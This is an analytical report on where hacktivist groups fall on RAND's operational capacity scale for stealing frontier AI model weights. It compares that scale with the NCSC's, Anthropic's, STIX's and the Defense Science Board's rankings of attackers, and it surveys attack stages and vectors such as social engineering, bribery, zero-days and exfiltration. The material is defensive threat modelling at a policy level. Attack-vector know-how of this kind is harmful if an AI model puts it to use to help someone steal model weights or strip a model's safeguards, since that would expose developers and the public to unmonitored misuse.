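# Where hacktivist groups fall on attacker capability scales for frontier model theft

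## Model weights, hacktivists and the stages of a theft

Hacktivists are people or groups who attack computer systems for a political or social cause rather than for money. Companies that build advanced AI have to plan for attacks by hacktivists as well as by criminals, foreign intelligence services and their own staff. These companies most need to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Security planners usually rank attackers by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind an operation. The best-known ranking for AI companies comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, which sorted attack operations into five categories of increasing capacity. Hacktivists are hard to place in these categories because the term covers both people who flood a town council's website with traffic for an afternoon and people who spend months inside a government network.

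### What a thief of weights gets

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers and a plan for combining them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers to make the output a little better each time. The finished numbers are the weights, which ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* calls "the trained values". A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

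Nearly all the cost of building such a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. A thief pays none of this and, by RAND's account, needs only the model's plan, called the architecture, and computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from their structure anyway. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. That figure somewhat understates the difficulty, because a model this large runs at a useful speed only on a cluster of specialised processors, which someone has to own or rent. A loose group of volunteers would probably find that harder than a company or a state would, but it is still a small obstacle compared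 with training the model from scratch.

Stealing the weights also frees the attacker from the developer's controls. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model over the internet. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, block it or close the customer's account. These controls are not part of the weights, so a copy does not include them. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a copy does include that training, but whoever holds the weights can train them further. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes strip the guardrails from models that anyone may download, and the same applies to a stolen model. RAND judges that "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible" once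 an attacker has the weights.

News stories often confuse stealing a model with gaining access to one. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release and had offered only to selected organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they had guessed where the model was located. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used that position to get into the model's protected environment and then let colleagues in. Despite the word "leaked", these people were using the model while it ran on someone else's machines. The owner of the machines can shut such users out, but can't revoke a copy of the weights. Criminals who hijack companies' paid access to AI models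 can also be shut out. They have run up charges of as much as $1 million at some victims, but only until somebody revoked the access.

Model weights also differ from a company's other technical secrets. Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). Design details are small, and RAND points out that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave with it.

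The size of a frontier model's weights slows their theft. RAND estimated in 2024 that they take up terabytes of storage and expected them to grow substantially. Sending one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. Five terabytes would take about four and a half days, or about eleven hours over a connection ten times as fast. Size is one of the few factors here that help the defender, and RAND expects it to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

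### Hacktivism is a motive

Analysts now define hacktivism by the motive for an attack, whatever the method. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts the incidents it recorded in 2025 by motive, attributing 57.3% to ideology, 29.3% to money and 5.9% to espionage by groups with ties to a state. Oxblood Ruffin, who founded the group Hacktivismo in 1999, wanted a narrower definition and argued that flooding or defacing websites should not count as hacktivism.

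The 57.3% figure is a share of incidents and doesn't measure danger. Many of those incidents were brief floods of traffic against public websites, and ENISA judged that financially motivated incidents, especially ransomware, had the greatest short-term impact. A group's cause helps a defender guess whom it will target and what it will do with anything it takes, but not how skilled it is. ENISA (2025), the agency's previous yearly survey, describes KillSecurity, a group that began as pro-Russia hacktivists and in June 2024 opened a ransomware service, which supplies other criminals with software for locking victims' files. Its members were presumably about as skilled after the change as before it. The agency's newer survey adds that criminals, hacktivists and state operators increasingly use similar tools and similar ways of getting in, which makes it harder to tell from an attack who carried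 it out.

The term "hacktivist" covers several kinds of attacker. Volunteer crowds lend their computers to an organiser, as supporters of the pro-Russia group NoName057(16) do through the DDoSia platform. Small skilled teams break into networks and steal documents or cause damage. Lone intruders do the same, usually under a pseudonym. State fronts present themselves as activists while a government runs, funds or directs them, a practice that ENISA calls "faketivism". CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, refers to pro-Russia groups as "supposed hacktivists".

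### The stages of a theft

Stealing data from a network takes a series of steps, and the attacker can fail at any of them. Specialists call this sequence a kill chain. Attackers in real intrusions repeat earlier steps, but the order is roughly as follows.

The attacker first needs some access, which may come from a stolen password, a deceptive email, a flaw in a machine that faces the internet, or an insider (an employee or contractor who already has legitimate access). This access alone is often of little use. When RAND asked experts to score how feasible various attacks were, it told them to count an attack as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A flaw that merely let the attacker run code on "a random company device with no useful permissions" did not count.

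An intruder needs wider privileges to get closer to the weights. An ordinary account opens only ordinary files, so the intruder looks for the credentials of people or programs with more rights and uses them to move from machine to machine. This takes time, and meanwhile the defenders change passwords, replace equipment and read their logs. Keeping access to a network for weeks or months despite this is called persistence. RAND observes that most "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for capable long-term intruders such as state hacking units, go undiscovered for years.

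Attackers must also find the data, and outsiders seldom know where the valuable files are. There may also be extra, less secure copies, which RAND lists among the ways around an organisation's main defences.

The last step is exfiltration, copying the data out of the victim's systems. This is probably easy in most political leaks, because a few thousand emails hardly stand out from a day's normal traffic, but it may well be the hardest step when the data is terabytes of weights. A group that has stolen a ministry's correspondence has shown that it can manage the earlier stages, at least on that network, but not that it can move a file thousands of times larger past people watching for such a transfer.

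A breach at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suggests how quickly the earlier stages of a theft can go. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked one of the company's cloud suppliers on October 23, 2026. The next day, the intruder used the supplier to reach Fireworks' own development machines and ran an unauthorised job there. The hackers got billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks had already found another breach on October 6, in which a criminal group took, among other things, "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into a system. Intruders look for these keys when they want wider privileges.

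### Why disruption is easier

Most hacktivist attacks involve none of these stages. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. The attacker needs the site's public address and enough machines, which volunteers can lend and criminals rent out. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password and never enters the network. The site normally comes back when the traffic stops, and the attacker has taken nothing from the victim.

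Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, DDoS attacks made up 91.5% of the hacktivist incidents that ENISA recorded against EU member states, while claimed intrusions made up 5.1% and data breaches 3.4%. Even the DDoS attacks seldom had much effect. Two groups that ENISA found slightly more disruptive than the rest, Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, slowed or interrupted a website in about 1.5% of their attacks, and NoName057(16), the most prolific group, caused almost no confirmed outages. These numbers rest largely on the groups' own claims. Groups exaggerate, which would inflate the share of intrusions, but intruders who want to stay inside a network do not announce it, which would lower that share. Neither effect seems likely to be big enough to change the overall pattern.

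Defacement, in which the attacker replaces a web page with his own message, falls somewhere in between. It requires a break-in, but only to the web server, which is already reachable from the internet. The attacker doesn't need to go any further, or to hide what he has done, because he wants visitors to see it.

An AI company cannot entirely separate its weights from its public service. Customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate the systems that run it. Even so, flooding the customer interface with traffic would only keep customers out. A group's long list of DDoS attacks is therefore good evidence that it can organise people and keep them going, but almost no evidence that it could steal anything.

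### Zero-days and known vulnerabilities

In ENISA's 2026 survey, exploiting vulnerabilities accounts for 60.4% of the routes to unauthorised access. This figure combines two kinds of flaw that require very different things of the attacker.

A known vulnerability is a flaw that someone has publicly reported. It usually gets an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and the vendor usually issues a fix. Attackers can read the catalogue too, and with some competence they can exploit the flaw in systems whose owners have not installed the fix.

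A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor and the defenders do not yet know about. No fix exists, so defenders can only limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Each use risks revealing the flaw, and careful organisations will soon patch it once it is known. Zero-days can also be expensive. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for one that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, but adds that one more attack costs much less for a state that develops such tools routinely. RAND also distinguishes attackers who can find an individual zero-day from those with a ready supply, which matters when the attacker has to get through several layers of defence.

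A zero-day in a group's hands therefore suggests that the group has money, talent or an ally who gave it the exploit. A theft doesn't always require a zero-day, though. According to Tom's Hardware, the outsiders who gained access to Mythos seem to have used a contractor's access and ordinary internet research tools. An attacker who does have a zero-day must still find the weights and get them out.

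### No known case so far

Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights by hacktivists. Weights have leaked in other ways, and other people carried out the nearest recent break-ins. The Fireworks intruders were criminals, and the losses that Greig lists do not include weights. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of known thefts is poor evidence about states. It is better evidence about hacktivists, who mostly attack to be noticed and would have every reason to boast of a success. The exception would be a group that wanted to use the model, or one quietly working for a government.

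## How RAND's scale measures an attack

No theft of a frontier model by hacktivists is on record, so planners have to estimate what a hacktivist group could do from the resources it might put into an attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out RAND's scale, which is meant to give AI companies and governments common terms for such estimates. The scale sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A table links the two by scoring the estimated likelihood that each category of attacker would succeed with each method.

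### The five categories

| Category and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The attacker's own | None beforehand |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | None beforehand for outsiders; significant for an insider |
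| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from cybersecurity, espionage, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | State resources, plus access built over decades |

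Each row marks the upper limit of its category. OC3, for example, covers operations that are too capable for OC2 but that Nevo and colleagues call "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the ten professionals in the table. Three good hackers working together for a month exceed OC2, so they share a category with a syndicate that can put in more than ten times as much labour. RAND describes the categories as thresholds on a continuum, and an operation just over a threshold is closer in capability to those just below it than to those at the top of its own category.

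The step from OC2 to OC3 matters most for hacktivists. "Several" has no fixed value, but if it means four each time, an OC2 operation uses four weeks of one person's time, or just under one person-month. An OC3 operation uses four months of ten people's time, or 40 person-months. That is about 43 times the labour, and the budget grows a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1 million. Going from OC1 to OC2 takes only seven times the labour and ten times the money. Going from OC3 to OC4 takes 30 times the labour and ten times the money, although an OC4 attacker also has things that money doesn't easily buy, such as a government's legal protection.

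The definitions leave open whether the budget includes wages. This matters for hacktivists because many of them are unpaid. A dedicated group of ten could put in 40 person-months without having a million dollars. Because the definition compares capability, the group's operation would count as OC3 if it could do roughly what the paid team could do. The group would still lack whatever the paid team spent the rest of its money on, such as servers or a bribe.

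Nevo and colleagues put a senior researcher who steals from his own company in OC3, the same category as a ten-person syndicate, because a company needs a comparable investment to defend against either, even though some of the measures differ. The employee's motive doesn't affect the category, so someone on the staff who copied the weights as a political protest would be running an OC3 operation with almost no budget.

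### The scale ranks operations

RAND's scale rates single operations, so a group has no fixed place on it. According to Nevo and colleagues, for example, the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 is reserved for the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. The same intelligence agency can therefore run operations in both categories.

Lower on the scale, too, an untargeted or low-priority attack by a capable hacker group belongs in OC2, whatever the group could have done with more effort. An attack by an experienced hacker who uses the same technique indiscriminately ("spray and pray") belongs in OC1.

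A hacktivist group's past attacks are imperfect evidence of its capability because they show only what it chose to do. A group that has spent two years on nuisance attacks may be incapable of anything harder, or its goals may never have required more. One demanding intrusion is better evidence of the group's upper limit than hundreds of easy attacks, though a planner still has to ask whether the group could do it again against a better-prepared victim.

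The category titles are only examples, and the definition overrides the title where they conflict. A political group can run an OC3 operation even though it is neither a crime syndicate nor an insider. People with no professional standing no longer count as OC1 once their skill and time exceed its limits.

Nevo and colleagues do not name hacktivists in the definitions, where their examples are hobbyists, professional hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and states. Their appendix of real attacks does include a group of hacktivists who got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada (a headline cited there gives the number as 150,000). This gave the group access to live pictures, stored video and, in some cases, the internal networks of Verkada's customers.

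The appendix lists the Verkada breach under evading physical access controls, meaning the digital locks, alarms and cameras that protect a building. That method gets the lowest possible score for OC1, OC2 and OC3. Nevo and colleagues note that someone with access to the cameras could have used them to help with a break-in, but that the group did not, so the case doesn't show that hacktivists can carry out such an attack. Elsewhere the appendix describes what is evidently the same breach as a case of exposed credentials, after a misconfigured server revealed the keys to Verkada's internal systems. Exploiting exposed credentials scores 3 out of 5 even for amateurs. The breach is evidence that hacktivists can take advantage of a large company's mistake, which requires much less capability than a physical attack.

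### Scoring 38 ways to the weights

An attack vector is one way of getting closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues list 38 of them, from exploiting unpatched software to seizing a data centre with soldiers. They found real cases or close analogies for nearly all of them, though none in which weights were stolen. They score each vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

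These percentages assume that the victim is an average technology company with the ordinary protections of SL1, which Nevo and colleagues consider insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the odds against a company that guards its weights well. If a method consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assume that the victim has that defence. Success only means getting closer to the weights, so a score of 4 for a method does not mean a 60 to 80% chance of stealing the model.

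The score also depends on the attacker's willingness. It is an estimate of the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that he would do so when he needed to, given the cost and the risk. The table has no separate column for hacktivists, who could be more or less willing than criminals. A group that wants publicity may not think months of quiet work worthwhile, while a committed activist may accept a risk of prison that a professional thief would refuse.

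A method with a low score can still matter to defenders, because each percentage applies to one operation against one target, and many attempts raise the odds that at least one succeeds. If ten independent operations each had a 10% chance, which is well inside the lowest band, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%. Real attempts on the same company are not fully independent, because a defence that stops one group will often stop the next.

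Counting the scores gives a picture of what each category of attacker can do:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors scoring above 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Vectors scoring 4 or 5 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| Average score | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The average score rises more between OC2 and OC3 than at any other step. Averages are a crude measure because the bands are wide, but the number of usable vectors also nearly doubles. An OC2 attacker has only two vectors with a score of 4: attacking software the victim hasn't updated, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access.

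Nevo and colleagues cite Lapsus$, a loosely organised group with teenagers among its members, which reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung by methods that included deceiving chosen employees and hijacking phone numbers. The appendix doesn't describe Lapsus$ as a hacktivist group, but it looked more like one than like a syndicate with a payroll. A scale based on resources will tend to underrate groups like this, at least for attacks that skill at deception can accomplish.

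Nine vectors score 1 in each of the first three categories. They are deliberate backdoors in security products, reconstructing a model's weights from its answers, side-channel attacks (which read signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions), evading physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-ins, military takeover, placing an agent among job candidates, and gaining leverage over the whole organisation. Nevo and colleagues count eight in their text, so either the text or the table contains an error. Most of these methods require a standing organisation with trained agents or laboratories, which hacktivists without state backing lack.

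### What changes between OC2 and OC3

Eleven vectors rise by two points or more between OC2 and OC3. The table below groups them by kind and shows how much the experts agreed about methods of each kind.

| Kind of attack | Vectors with the largest rises | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Through people | Bribes and cooperation (1 to 4), extortion (1 to 4) | Opinions varied widely |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems (1 to 3), access to devices kept elsewhere (1 to 3), planted portable devices (2 to 4) | Opinions varied widely |
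| Through suppliers | Services and equipment (2 to 4), outside code in the company's software (2 to 4) | Opinions varied widely |
| Specific to AI | Flaws in machine-learning software (2 to 4), sabotage of its supply chain (2 to 4) | Most agreed that the answer was very uncertain |
| Ordinary digital intrusion | Gaining wider privileges (3 to 5), single zero-days (2 to 4) | Opinions varied little |

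The chance for bribery and extortion rises the most, from at most 20% to between 60% and 80%. Nevo and colleagues do not explain the increase for each vector, but money must be part of the reason for this one. A $10,000 budget is unlikely to persuade a well-paid engineer to risk his career and freedom, but $1 million might.

A hacktivist group that outgrows OC2 should not automatically be given every score in the OC3 column, because each score belongs to whichever member of the category is best at that method. OC3's members vary widely. An employee can physically reach machines that a foreign syndicate can't, while the syndicate can run a long campaign through a supplier, which the employee probably can't do. The 29 usable vectors are therefore a combined list, and no real operation is likely to have all of them. A group of volunteer hackers might match the syndicate at stealing passwords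 and gaining wider privileges but still be no better than an OC2 attacker at bribery.

Of the eleven large rises, seven are in the three areas where experts disagreed most, two are in the AI-specific area, where they mostly agreed that nobody knew, and two are in ordinary digital intrusion. The OC3 column is therefore most reliable for the skills that hacktivists are most likely to have. It is less reliable for people, buildings and suppliers, where a hacktivist group would probably fall furthest short of a syndicate anyway.

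### Where the scores came from

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in information security. Of the rest, six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND describes none of them as chosen for knowledge of hacktivists, which fits the absence of hacktivists from the definitions.

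The experts first estimated how feasible each vector was for each category. RAND then showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are not true averages, and Nevo and colleagues call them a "center of mass" of opinion. They overruled the experts only where evidence contradicted them, for instance when someone called a method infeasible for a type of attacker who had used it several times.

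This procedure is reasonable for a subject with so little public data, but readers of the published table cannot tell whether an unchallenged score had wide support or attracted little attention. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, which is reassuring here because the first three categories are the ones relevant to hacktivists working without a state.

### From scores to security levels

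A system at SL1 to SL4 can probably stop operations, or most operations, in the category with the same number. The definition of SL5 is more tentative, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

For each security level, RAND describes a benchmark, which is a set of measures that a company at that level should have, including all the measures of the levels below it. Most protections against an attack vector go in the lowest level whose matching category of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, so protections against it start at SL1, with multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides the password). Bribery first scores above 1 for OC3, so a programme against insider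 threats appears only at SL3. Experts then used their judgement to adjust the benchmarks, partly because some measures work only in combination and partly because a company needs a second layer of defence in case the first one fails.

The benchmark a company needs against a hacktivist operation therefore depends on whether the operation counts as OC2 or OC3. SL2 should stop most operations by a single capable professional, but it makes no provision for insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues call one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company whose weights would interest criminal syndicates needs SL3 anyway, so placing hacktivists in OC3 would not change its plans much. The placement matters more to a company that has reached only SL2 and must decide how urgently to move to SL3.

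The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. Above SL3, they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo and colleagues offer the benchmarks as a rough guide and warn against treating them as a standard. A company that meets every item of SL3 therefore has good reason to expect that it can stop a syndicate, but no guarantee.

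### The same categories in 2026

RAND has since applied the scale to a different target, the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper keeps the five categories from 2024 and all their numbers, so a placement made under the old definitions still holds. The limits therefore don't explicitly account for how much more a small team can do with today's AI tools.

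The list of vectors did change and now has 44 entries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited and six as new. The new ones include shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in person) and drawing secrets out of employees in friendly conversation. But the two lists do not match entry for entry. For example, direct access to zero-days at scale has its own entry in 2024 but not in 2026. The scoring method also changed. Twenty experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale.

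These experts thought several methods were feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers. The supplier result differs from 2024, when the supplier vectors scored 1 for OC1. Attacks through open-source software may have become easier, but the new rating method or the different target could also explain the change, so it would be rash to apply the newer result to model weights.

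Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count an employee who helps an attacker for the sake of a cause under bribes and cooperation. One of their examples, taken from the 2024 report, is Ana Montes, a spy who was recruited for her ideological views. This matters for interpreting the jump from 1 to 4. Most hacktivists can't afford bribes, but a group with a popular cause may find someone willing to help for free. Nothing suggests that this is common, and a group can't count on one of the few people with access to the weights being a sympathiser.

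Know-how, such as a model's architecture, is also much easier to carry away than weights. A company may reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. A hacktivist group with no realistic chance of stealing the weights might then still learn how the company trained the model. The group would need computing power, data and skilled engineers to build anything with that knowledge, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks them can pass the secret to someone who has them.

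## Where other scales place hacktivists

RAND's category definitions do not mention hacktivists, so a planner has to place them by their capabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) groups hacktivists with novices, while the AI company Anthropic lists them alongside organised crime. These placements conflict less than they seem to, because the NCSC was ranking attackers by skill and Anthropic was deciding which attackers its defences had to stop.

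### The NCSC's lowest column

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, forecasts how much AI would help different attackers up to 2025. Its main table sorts attackers into three levels of capability. Highly capable states are in the top level. The middle level contains other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups. Hacktivists are in the lowest level, with "less-skilled hackers-for-hire" and opportunistic criminals. The NCSC describes attackers at this level as having "novice cyber skills, limited resource".

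The analysts expected AI to help the lowest column, which includes hacktivists, most with getting passwords and with phishing and other ways of deceiving people. They expected it to give no help with lateral movement (going from machine to machine inside a network). On this forecast, hacktivists would get into more networks but would be no better at reaching anything valuable inside them.

The NCSC assumed that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur during its forecast period, which is now over. Its "no uplift" entry for lateral movement looks especially doubtful. In 2026 Anthropic's tests showed a meaningful leap in the offensive cyber ability of its model Mythos 5, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The NCSC also excluded threats to AI systems from its assessment, so it wasn't estimating anyone's chances of stealing a model.

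The NCSC divided most kinds of attacker by ability. It put states in two columns and separated organised criminals from opportunistic ones, but it listed hacktivists as a single group. A reader could easily conclude that no capable hacktivists exist, though the NCSC may have thought them too rare to matter in a national forecast.

### Anthropic's list of attackers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It was concerned that such a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes the security standard from version 2.2 of the company's safety policy, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at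 stealing model weights".

The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees without access to the weights, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left out state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state actors "with state-level resourcing or backing" that can develop new attack chains using zero-days. An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each of which makes the next possible.

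Anthropic did not name the ten, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is a hacktivist group. The words "or backing" could cover a hacktivist group that is a front for a state. Such a group could fit both the list of attackers the defences must stop and the list of those they need not. The exclusion presumably takes precedence because it is more specific.

An independent group would find it hard to meet the exclusion, which requires both state-level resources or backing and the ability to build new attack chains with zero-days. A few volunteers who found one zero-day on their own would still be among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. That demanding promise implies a much higher ceiling on hacktivists' capability than the NCSC's table does.

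The company excluded these attackers because it believed a stolen model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, and it expected further testing to confirm this. That reasoning is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists. It is weaker for the ten non-state actors, because a group that is excellent at breaking into networks may know no biology and could still gain a great deal from a model that helped it make a weapon.

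In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving out the strongest attackers, saying that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". According to the blogger's summary of the August report, Anthropic added that no other frontier developer can stop them either. This reason applies whether or not the attacker would benefit from the model.

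### What replaced the list

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, no longer lists attackers. Instead, it sets out the argument a developer should be able to make about each kind of dangerous model. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should show that theft of the weights would not make "individual users and relatively small teams" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft".

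For models that could help create new weapons far worse than past pandemics, or that could automate AI research, the argument must also cover well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. The policy's appendix says that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid, but it gives no separate reason for dropping the list of attackers.

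The new wording sorts attackers by size and resources, which suits hacktivists better than sorting by type of group, because a handful of activists is a relatively small team whatever its cause. But "opportunistic theft" is narrower than the old list, which covered organised crime groups and terrorist organisations however patient they were. A small team that spent four months on one company would not be acting opportunistically, and the text doesn't make clear whether the precautions should be enough to stop it.

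These passages are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. For models in the first group, it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. This plan still covers hacktivists, because the February Risk Report lists them among the attackers that the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop. The August report also lists them, according to the blogger's summary.

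Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the same wording on small teams and opportunistic theft. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

### Other companies and the EU

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels and has no attacker list of its own. The September 2025 version recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is enough against hacktivists if they belong in OC2, but not if they belong in OC3.

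OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 focuses on security controls such as managing access and securing the software supply chain. It calls for an analysis of likely threats but doesn't include a ranking of attackers in which hacktivists could be placed.

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Hacktivists belong in the second group, though the code does not name them. Companies must consider their models' current and expected capabilities when setting the goal, but the code doesn't specify how skilled an outsider they should prepare for. Two companies could both write "non-state external threats" in their goals, even if one meant amateurs and the other meant a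 crime syndicate.

### Scales of skill

Two older scales, neither written for AI companies, rank attackers mainly by what they can do. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set out six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Attackers in tiers I and II use known vulnerabilities. Tier I attackers depend on other people's tools, while tier II attackers can write their own. Attackers in tiers III and IV find new vulnerabilities. In tiers V and VI, states create vulnerabilities, for instance by tampering with a product before the customer receives it.

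STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format that security teams use to exchange information about attackers. Version 2.1 has separate fields for an attacker's type, sophistication and resources. Hacktivists come under the type "activist". The seven sophistication values are none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. Much of the wording for the upper values comes from the Defense Science Board.

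The resource levels are individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. A club is a lasting group of volunteers, and the standard's example is activists who exchange tips on a blog. A contest is a short-lived effort towards one goal, such as the original OpIsrael campaign, whose organisers called for volunteers to disrupt Israel's internet for a day. Both examples are in the lower half of the scale, but an analyst can still record an activist group as a team with expert skills.

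The table below matches these scales to RAND's categories. The matches are only approximate because RAND rates single operations by their resources, while the other scales mostly rate attackers.

| RAND | NCSC column | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (version 2.2) | STIX sophistication | STIX resources | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Lowest | Covered | None or minimal | Individual, club or contest | Tier I |
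| OC2 | Lowest | Covered | Intermediate or advanced | Individual or club | Tier I or II |
| OC3 | Middle | Covered, except insiders with access to the weights | Advanced or expert | Team or organization | Tier II or III |
| OC4 | Middle or highest | Mostly excluded | Innovator | Government | Tier IV |
| OC5 | Highest | Excluded | Strategic | Government | Tier V or VI |

RAND and Anthropic agree about broad, untargeted campaigns by states. Anthropic's standard covers these campaigns, and RAND would put them in a low category.

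### One label for very different attackers

The word "hacktivist" can cover attackers with very different capabilities. One example is a volunteer who lends a computer to NoName057(16) through the DDoSia platform. Another is the group that got into Verkada's security cameras. A third, hypothetical example is a team of ten skilled activists who spend months on one target and find their own zero-day.

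All three belong in the NCSC's lowest column and fall under Anthropic's standard. In STIX they share the type "activist" but differ in sophistication, from none or minimal for the volunteer to expert for the team. The Verkada group is harder to rate because it got in through Verkada's mistake and may be capable of more than that break-in required.

On RAND's scale, the volunteer's contribution is at most OC1 and the hypothetical team's operation is OC3. Because "hacktivist" covers both, a planner can't infer much from the label about what to expect.

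The NCSC's placement is sound for the typical hacktivist, who floods websites with traffic. But a company guarding model weights is more concerned with the exceptional group that might reach them, since typical hacktivists never will. If the company treated the NCSC's column as an upper limit, it would prepare for OC2 at most.

The breadth of the label "hacktivist" is less of a problem in a list of attackers to stop. Anthropic promised to stop hacktivists in general, which includes the most capable of them, apart from any among the excluded ten. The promise is hard to check because nobody has published an agreed upper limit for hacktivist skill. An auditor would have to choose one before testing whether the defences were good enough.

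Attackers can also become more capable while their label stays the same. Hacktivists were on the list in 2025 and still are in 2026, but stopping them may now require a stronger defence. The blogger's summary of the August Risk Report includes Anthropic's warning that models are improving faster than defences, so motivated attackers may outpace what a company can reliably stop. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of accessing a model without safeguards.

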